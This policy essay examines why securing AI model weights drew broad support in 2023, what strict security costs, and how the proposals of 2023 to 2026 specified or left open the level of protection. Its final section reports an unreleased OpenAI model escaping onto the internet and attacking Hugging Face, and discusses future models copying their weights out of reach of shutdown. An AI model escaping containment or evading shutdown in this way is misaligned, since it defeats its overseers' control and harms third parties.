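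But the downsides depend on how much security someone has in mind. DasSarma's encrypted storage has few. Karnofsky, however, said that governments should "arguably" require companies to treat every AI model as top-secret material, with networks cut off from the outside world, and he called such rules draconian and "incredibly painful". In the interviews that 80,000 Hours compiled, Nick Joseph of Anthropic said that security often ends in a trade-off with productivity, and imagined an extreme case in which only one person has access to the model. A rule like that clearly has large downsides. People who support security because it is low-risk are therefore supporting only the milder measures.

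Strong security makes some safety research harder. People who study what goes on inside a model often need its weights, and many of them work at universities or small nonprofits. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky asked companies to find ways to work with outside safety researchers, and admitted that this could be challenging. He recommended strong security in the same list of basics but didn't mention that it makes such collaboration harder. Ladish's experiment on Llama 2, which helped the case for security, was itself possible only because Meta had published the weights.

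Collins said that at DeepMind, even the office layout encouraged people to share their work. In government, the cooler your work was, the fewer people you could tell about it, and everyone wanted to be behind the most locked doors. He didn't think there was a simple solution, and said labs and governments would have to decide how much openness to give up. I think the loss to safety research is modest as long as the strictest rules apply to only a few models and researchers can still study slightly older ones. It would be much larger if the dangerous behaviour that researchers most need to understand appeared only in the restricted models.

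Another possible downside is false comfort. Wiblin suggested that a company might spend an enormous amount on security and still only raise the price of a theft to a billion dollars, which a state could easily afford. Perhaps, he said, it would be more honest to tell companies not to train such models at all. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought that a company full of excellent security staff who all said the model wasn't safe would feel less secure than companies did in 2023, when nobody really knew whether their models were safe. That seems right as long as managers listen to their staff. He also didn't see how a refusal to train could work unless the whole world agreed to it forever.

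DasSarma had more sympathy for not training very capable models, and said the difficulty of protecting them was one reason not to want to train them. But she expected people to find such models too alluring to resist, and thought someone had to build the defences anyway.

Theft might also matter less than it seems if newer models soon overtake the stolen one. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, said that this depends on what the thief wants. In an economic contest between countries, being overtaken matters, although a stolen model might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. If the thief wants to do something terrible with the model, the release of a better one a few months later makes no difference.

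His answer doesn't help if anyone can download an equally dangerous model. So security is useful in many futures, but most useful in those where the leading developers don't publish their weights. In 2023, people disagreed about whether developers should publish weights.

### Trade secrets and spies

Companies had their own reasons to like this request. 80,000 Hours pointed out in its introduction to the DasSarma interview that a business that has spent $100 million on a product doesn't want someone to steal it in two seconds and put it online for free.

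Officials also had reasons to favor security. Collins said that worries about AI and hacking, or AI and biological weapons, fit well with what people in national security already cared about. He also said that governments help protect some sensitive industries from theft by foreign states and criminals. For less familiar ideas, he suggested that advocates willing to "cheapen yourself a little bit" could appeal to what policymakers want, such as an edge over China. Advocates could explain to an official why foreign spies shouldn't have the best American AI without making that compromise.

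This would explain why two groups with the power to block the request didn't bother. Karnofsky's essay for companies offers a way to check how far this explanation goes. When an AI company said that a decision was for the benefit of humanity, he often asked himself whether it could be "justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully". Commercial interest justifies keeping out the teenagers of Lapsus$, but it mostly doesn't justify making a company's own researchers much slower to keep out a foreign intelligence service, which is the kind of protection Karnofsky was asking for. If self-interest explains the lack of opposition, companies should be happy with the request up to the level of security that suits their business, and less happy with anything beyond it.

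The survey somewhat supports this explanation. Lab staff were less supportive than others of outside standards, military-grade security, and notifying a government before deploying a powerful model. On notification, they averaged 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics and 1.0 in civil society. But none of these differences was statistically significant.

Other answers from lab staff fit poorly with a wish to guard trade secrets. They supported letting researchers from other labs examine a model much more than anyone else did, averaging 1.2 against 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society, although these gaps weren't significant either. The lab staff in this sample were probably answering out of concern for safety rather than to protect company property. About half of the sample had no trade secrets to protect and supported security anyway. So self-interest may explain why companies and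 ministries didn't campaign against the request, but it doesn't explain why strategists liked it.

A cynic might add that strict security helps big companies because their small competitors can't afford it. Collins thought that people who are extremely worried about extinction tend to prefer a few consolidated developers working closely with the government, while less worried people care more about open science and small players' access to the best models. He was discussing a broad range of restrictive policies, but the point applies to security. A university would probably give up on working with a frontier model if it had to follow the rules for classified material.

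This objection had little force in 2023 because the proposals mostly covered a few very rich companies. It would matter more if a government applied the same rules to smaller developers.

The alliance with national security officials is also weak because its members may want security for different reasons. A hawk may want secure labs so that America can win, while Karnofsky wanted them so that careful developers could take their time, so they can support the same security bill and then disagree about what to do next. Wiblin told Collins that it seemed perilous for the US to try to beat China by training a decisive model first, because China would probably just steal it, and Collins agreed that this was a huge concern. Better security would weaken that argument for caution, since a country that can keep its lead has more reason to race for one.

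Strict security could also conflict with other ideas that Collins liked. He considered skilled immigration reform close to a no-brainer, and noted that the US and China were still each other's leading partners in AI research. Serious vetting of staff for foreign ties would make both skilled immigration and US-China research collaboration harder, while basic measures such as better passwords would not.

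### An existing profession

Karnofsky told Wiblin that security, unlike some of his other priorities, was a relatively mature field, so people could learn it elsewhere and then apply it to AI. Nobody could learn alignment that way. Security also has published standards and auditors who know how to check compliance with them. Collins described a compliance officer at a mid-sized company who wants to use AI responsibly but has no such standards to follow. The officer searches online and finds about a thousand papers, some on the duties of users and some on the "paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that turns the world into paperclips. That person would likely be grateful for a checklist.

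The survey comes close to testing this explanation directly, because respondents agreed much more with the statement on security standards than with a similarly worded one on company-wide risk management. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents didn't know what the risk management statement was about.

Risk management is not a new field either. One of the statement's two examples was an established international standard. The other was a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and Collins said many companies had found it very helpful. Security was probably more popular because AI experts were more familiar with it, not because the field was more mature. Almost everyone has dealt with security at work, if only by having to change a password, while very few people have sat on a risk committee.

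Security's familiarity can reassure possible opponents, but it also gave possible allies a reason to leave the work to others. The biggest objection Karnofsky heard to promoting security was that AI companies could just hire the best people, since security experts already exist in large numbers, whereas alignment is weird and needs weird people. This was an objection to spending charitable money and scarce talent on security, not to security itself.

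Karnofsky answered that hiring security staff was a nightmare. When Open Philanthropy was looking for someone, he asked a security professional to keep an eye out for candidates. The professional laughed at him and said all the good people had well-paid, exciting jobs where they barely had to work. Karnofsky also said that a company can't just add security when it needs it.

The second point is stronger than the first, because even the best people need time to change how a company works. A charity's trouble with hiring doesn't show that a rich AI company would have the same trouble. Karnofsky allowed that AI companies might one day be able to hire all the best people, though he didn't think they were close to doing so in 2023.

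The field is also least mature where the strategists needed it most, in stopping very advanced, well-funded attackers. Wiblin asked DasSarma whether it was true that no reliable way existed to keep such an attacker from stealing data, and she said it kind of was. She described a state's attack on iPhones that, like Pegasus, needed no action from the owner. The phone's software for unpacking compressed images was so flexible that the attackers could build a small virtual computer inside it, which they used to take control. The defences she could think of were to let phones access almost nothing, or not to have phones. A company that followed every existing standard could therefore still be attacked through its employees' phones.

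### A request without a price

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording makes agreement easier. If so, this would be especially true of requests for security, because readers could take "adequate measures" against espionage, Karnofsky's "strong" security or Muehlhauser's "extra-stringent" security to mean whatever level they found reasonable.

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though, because nearly all fifty statements were vague and some scored much lower than others. Schuett and colleagues even used vagueness to explain low scores. They thought support for releasing models in stages, and for not publishing powerful weights, was lower because the statements were too general, when the right way to release a model depends on circumstances. They also guessed that registering large training runs with a government scored only 1.1 because the statement didn't say which government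 agency.

These explanations are compatible if opposition depends on which detail the reader has to supply. The security statements don't specify how much security, so everyone can pick an amount they like. The statement on registration doesn't specify the authority, and a reader can easily think of one they distrust. The statement about publishing weights leaves readers much less to fill in, since it means that people who want to download powerful models may not be able to.

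Pausing is the best example. The survey's statement that labs should pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities averaged 1.6, about the same as protection against espionage. (Lab staff gave it 1.4 and the others 1.9.) But an immediate pause was one of the most divisive proposals in the field. Joseph later described people who say "we should pause right now" and see everyone else saying no. Both proposals would have companies stop work, but the popular one would apply only if labs detected dangerous capabilities, which may never happen.

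Two proposals don't fit this explanation well. Third-party audits were among the most popular, although they require a company to let outsiders in. Nobody disagreed with screening customers, although it imposes an obvious burden. The second case isn't hard to explain, since the burden falls mostly on customers and the survey didn't ask them. The statement on audits may have been popular because it left open how deep an audit should go, but someone looking for vagueness could find it in almost any popular proposal.

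### Requests that divided people

The table compares protection against espionage with four other requests from the survey. The averages are from Schuett and colleagues, and the other entries are judgements about whether each of the five explanations applies.

| What labs should do | Average rating | Helps with many fears | Limited downside | Suits companies and officials | Has an existing model | Leaves the sacrifice open |
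|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect themselves against espionage | 1.6 | Yes | If modest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause if they detect dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Not publish powerful weights unless this is shown to be safe | 1.3 | Yes | No | Some companies | No | No |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Officials only | Partly | No |
| Not deploy models far beyond existing ones | 0.6 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

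The first explanation applies to all five requests, so it can't explain why some were more popular than others. If limited downside explained support, notifying a government should have been popular because it requires very little, but it was not especially popular. Self-interest and existing practice could both explain the support for security, but not for the conditional pause, which was popular without either advantage.

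Only the last column separates the top two requests from the bottom three. This is decent evidence that an open-ended request attracts less opposition, but it's far from proof, because there are only five requests and I knew the averages when I filled in the columns. Someone who thinks notifying a government has serious downsides, as Karnofsky might, could find the second explanation more plausible than I do.

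The comparison between theft and publication is the most useful because the two have so much in common. In both cases strangers get the weights permanently, so a person who fears misaligned AI, criminals or rival states should dislike both. Yet the limit on publishing drew more disagreement than any security statement did. The numbers are small, but the direction isn't surprising. Publication has defenders, including researchers, start-ups and people who distrust large companies, and they lose something when it is limited. Only thieves lose from a rule against theft, and no one was going to defend their interests.

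Security can keep meeting little opposition only as long as it appears to hurt no one but thieves. Once someone specifies how much security a company needs, its own researchers also begin to lose speed, easy access to the weights, and colleagues who can't pass the checks. If people didn't object because no one had named what they would have to give up, these researchers can be expected to object first.

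## What happened when the ask became specific

By mid-2023 hardly anyone objected to the idea that AI companies should take security seriously. To act on it, a company also has to know which measures to adopt, which attackers those measures must stop, when they must be in place and who pays for them. A fully specific request might say that by January 2027 every company that trains frontier models must keep the weights, at its own expense, in a facility that a leading intelligence service can't steal them from. Between 2023 and 2026 the US government, several companies and some researchers made the request more specific, but each of the main proposals left at least one of these details open.

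### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the third commitment was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". (An insider threat is an employee or contractor who might steal or leak.) The companies promised to:

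- treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business"
- limit access to the weights "to those whose job function requires it"
- set up "a robust insider threat detection program", in line with how they protect "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets"
- store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release"

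These promises include actual measures, unlike "take security seriously." But they tie the level of protection to how the company already protects its trade secrets, so a company that guards its secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still keep its promise. Karnofsky had asked for more security than commercial incentives would produce, and the companies promised roughly the commercial level. The limit on access is also loose, because many people at an AI company need the weights for their jobs.

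The promises initially covered only models more powerful than any already released, and the White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier. So the commitment did not cover GPT-4, presumably one of the most attractive models to steal that summer. Eight more companies signed in September, and for them the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model (Wang, Huang et al., 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

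The commitments had no legal force. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues took effect, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. The companies did not have to report on the security measures and faced no penalty for ignoring them, so the large number of signatories is weak evidence that they would accept anything expensive.

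### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden went further in his executive order of 30 October. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very powerful models. The companies had to report what physical and digital protections they used during training "against sophisticated threats", who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

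Unlike the commitments, this rule was legally binding, because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. But it only required companies to report their security measures and did not set a minimum standard, so a company with poor protection could comply by reporting that.

Even so, the reports would have given the government much of the visibility that Muehlhauser wanted from a licence, including during training. If the government had learned that several companies had weak security, it could then have written a standard.

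The government used the Defense Production Act to collect information in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finalised it, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 list by Fist, Khan and colleagues. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later order, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded one. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the mandatory reporting requirement.

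Trump signed his own order in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. These seem mainly meant to reassure companies that officials won't leak their models, rather than to make the companies themselves harder to steal from.

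### A student proposal with dates

In the summer of 2023, three students tried to turn the general request into a standard. They built on Muehlhauser's fifth idea and the survey's statements on security standards and military-grade security. They proposed borrowing practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for example requiring two people to act together on sensitive tasks. To limit the cost, they proposed applying the rules only to the people and systems involved in developing and running frontier models.

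The students specified which attackers they had in mind, well-resourced groups on the scale of nation-states, and set deadlines. Three companies would adopt advanced practices by the end of 2025, the whole industry would commit to them by 2027, and government regulation would follow by 2030. The students didn't want to rely on self-regulation for long because they expected companies that spent less on security to gain an advantage. The proposal won two prizes in a competition, but the students later dropped a planned survey and report on company security for lack of time.

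### What strict protection costs

In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that RAND's level 5, the one meant to stop a leading state, would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he warned that he didn't have a well-calibrated estimate. If he was right, a company that didn't pay for level 5 would have 50 percent more money for everything else than a rival with the same budget that did. Ladish thought that companies' own incentives might get them to level 3, and some of them to level 4, but not to level 5.

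He also cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research and development could take as long as five years, though he hoped this was wrong. At that pace, work that began on the day of his talk would finish in 2029.

RAND's later figures are more encouraging. Fist, Khan and colleagues cite its estimate that a level 5 data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at the scale of a large organisation. RAND's researchers wrote with high confidence that such a facility could protect a model for five years, using existing chips and no fundamental breakthroughs. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so the proof of concept would cost about half to two thirds as much and the large version about four times as much.

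But these estimates don't show that Ladish's guess was too high, because RAND priced a building for running finished models. Researchers developing the next model constantly change the code and run experiments, which is hard in a facility designed to keep its software fixed. Protecting a model that millions of strangers use is also difficult. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, made this point in 2025 when it warned that even having the option to secure some weights against states could take years. The RAND facility would suit a government agency with a few sensitive uses much better than it would suit ChatGPT.

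Restricting access also slows people down, and a construction budget doesn't include the time they lose. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware, even laptops, and expected companies to move them into data centres over time. That would clearly improve security, but researchers who had a copy at hand would then have to work through the data centre's controls. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for level 5, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for standards that developers can update and that reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible, while still plausibly stopping the most capable states.

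Ladish said that hiring laws limit how far companies can screen candidates, and that governments are better at screening and at countering espionage. Fist, Khan and colleagues want US intelligence agencies to help companies monitor software, compartmentalize information, watch buildings and mislead spies. Lab staff had rated background checks fairly highly in the 2023 survey, but probably few of them imagined working under an intelligence agency's supervision.

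Ladish thought that reaching level 5 would require heavy government involvement, partly because a company can't easily test itself against a state. Professional testers are less skilled than the best state hackers and can't use illegal methods such as planting a spy on the staff. But he didn't want the government to do the job alone, because he thought that technology companies had the best defenders, even though governments had the best attackers. Chinese hackers had taken 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including material useful for blackmail, and hackers had also got into the NSA and the FBI. This casts doubt on Karnofsky's impression that governments are often better than companies at keeping out determined thieves, at least for software. Ladish also worried about a government monopoly on such a powerful technology. He favoured a partnership but admitted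 that he had no clear plan for one.

### What the companies had delivered

In early 2024, Ladish made an informed guess that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. He had left Anthropic in 2022, so he was judging from outside. He saw progress, since Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people and the company planned to double it. He also expected that a state had already stolen model weights, though he could not point to a known case. He argued that most state hacking goes undetected, because most of the targets in leaked NSA records have never come up in public.

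Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 percent). The whole team settled the rest and attributed many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording.

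Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Its three indicators were a secure environment for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on access. The six companies in the table belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. A "yes" means that Wang and colleagues found published evidence.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Score |
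|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

The paper gives two averages for all 16 companies, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the tables show it with all three points. The companies earned 8 of the 48 available points without Palantir's three (17 percent) and 11 with them (22.9 percent). According to the text, no company got full marks and only Anthropic showed evidence of an insider programme, so 17 percent is probably the intended figure. The next-lowest commitment, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaged 34 percent.

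The low average makes the companies look worse than they probably were. They had never promised to publish their security measures and may have had good reasons not to. Anthropic scored zero for limiting access to its weights, more likely because it hadn't described its limits than because it had none. The eleven zeros also include companies that mostly don't develop models, and Meta, which published the weights of its best-known models. The six companies in the table earned 8 of 18 possible points, or 44 percent. Without Meta, the figure would be 53 percent, the same as the average for all companies on all 30 indicators.

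Still, all six had promised an insider programme, and only Anthropic had published evidence of one. Since each indicator was met by at least one company, Wang and colleagues argued that the others could disclose more without endangering their security.

The companies described their own efforts more favorably. OpenAI and Microsoft said they had built secure research environments and controlled who could use them. Eight of the 16 companies published something about how they were meeting the commitments. Anthropic kept a web page matching each promise to what it had done, which Wang and colleagues recommended as a model. The researchers were less impressed by general assurances, such as "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier developers had "already adopted" the White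 House commitments. That is compatible with the study's scores, because a company can adopt a commitment without showing how it carries it out.

Outside observers mostly agree about how far the companies had got. RAND thought most frontier developers might already be taking the measures in the lower levels of its scale. In 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote that AI companies couldn't stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing their weights and that no commercial AI data centre was close to level 5. These judgements and Ladish's all rely on RAND's scale, so they aren't independent, and none comes from a published inspection. But no company in these sources claims to have reached level 5.

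### Security in the lists of 2025 and 2026

Policy lists still included security after the strategists' first wave of requests. In 2025, CSET listed "relatively light-touch, low-cost measures" that the US government could take. It suggested that agencies immediately share threat information with companies, but on defending model weights against states, it only wanted the intelligence community and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to start exploring options. CSET thought the highest levels of security might need more than light-touch measures, with several agencies coordinating their efforts.

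OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, has seven minimum requirements and one sentence on security: "Companies should implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights." The wording is very close to the promise of 2023, but the enforcement around it is different. OpenAI also wanted yearly audits by an independent third party, reports when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive weights, and penalties for companies that don't comply. These measures would address Wang and colleagues' complaint that nobody could check the 2023 commitments.

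But OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how strong the protection must be or which attackers it must stop. An auditor could confirm that a company has an insider-threat programme without finding out whether it would catch a spy. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so a legislator who likes the sentence on security might still oppose the proposal.

Fist, Khan and colleagues published their 23 recommendations later in 2026, as a summary of a longer report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Fist had also co-written the 2023 submission to the White House science office. They were worried about AI that automates AI research but unsure how serious the risk was, so they looked for "low-regret" policies. Such policies had to target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring clear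 benefits even if the risk never materialised. They also couldn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

The recommendation on model weights is number 19, in a group about competition with China. The recommendations are numbered by subject, not importance. Under this one, CAISI and the NSA would write guidelines for security levels 4 and 5, and the government would build a prototype computing cluster at one of those levels. Companies, chipmakers or cloud providers could donate hardware for the pilot. In an emergency, a company could move its most sensitive weights to the cluster.

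This is much more specific than anything in the 2023 lists, since it names a level of protection, a foreign adversary and a price. It counts as low-regret mainly because the guidelines would be voluntary and the government would pay for much of the prototype. A requirement that every frontier lab reach level 5 at its own expense would probably have been too expensive to count as low-regret.

| Proposal | Protection | Attacker | Deadline | Who pays | Legal force |
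|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | As for trade secrets | Hackers and insiders | Immediate | Companies | None |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Reports only | "Sophisticated threats" | Rule within 90 days | Companies | Binding until January 2025 |
| Three students, 2023 | Borrowed from aviation and nuclear power | States and similar groups | 2025, 2027 and 2030 | Mostly companies | Voluntary, then regulation |
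| OpenAI, June 2026 | Unspecified | Hackers and insiders | None | Companies | Proposed federal law |
| Fist and colleagues, 2026 | Level 4 or 5 | Adversaries, including states | None | Government, with donated hardware | None for companies |

The general request is still easy to agree on. The Biden and Trump administrations both took it up in some form, as did leading companies and think tanks that disagree about much else. But the proposals that name a state as the attacker mostly rely on voluntary participation or public money, at least at first. The proposals that would soon bind companies don't specify how strong the protection must be. Ladish wanted governments to help get companies to level 5 even if the companies objected, and none of the five proposals goes that far.

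This suggests that strategists expected trouble if their proposals made companies pay. It doesn't prove that people would reject a strict requirement. Nobody repeated the 2023 survey with costs and dates attached, and a strategist writing for Congress may leave out a measure she supports because she doubts it can pass.

### When the thief is the model

In 2023 the strategists mostly worried about people breaking in to steal a model, though the survey also covered containing dangerous models. By 2026, keeping AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) inside their test environments was a practical problem. An unreleased OpenAI model got onto the internet and attacked the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face, and Anthropic found three similar incidents when it checked its own records.

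Fist and colleagues connect this to protecting weights, arguing that a cluster built to keep spies out would also make it safer to test models that might try to escape. They also want companies' counterintelligence programmes to watch for espionage by AI agents. OpenAI could shut down its model after the attack because it was still running on the company's own servers. Fist and colleagues worry that a future model could copy its weights to rented computers, where no single company or government could reliably switch it off. Containing such a model would require protecting its weights.

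Preventing theft and containing AI agents overlap less in the incidents that have already happened. No weights left OpenAI's servers in the attack on Hugging Face, so perfect protection against theft would not have prevented the attack. Background checks and guarded doors don't contain a model either, because the company deliberately puts it inside and gives it tools. Containing an agent means limiting what it can reach and do, which can make it less useful.

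OpenAI's blueprint still treats the subjects mostly separately. It covers loss of control under risk evaluations, and its sentence on weights mentions only cybersecurity and insiders. However, OpenAI also wants outside assessors to examine both model security and the company's internal monitoring. Containment is now part of the case for strict security, but not yet part of the standard request. The gap also matters for disclosure. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws on frontier AI that they examined, would have required OpenAI to report the attack.
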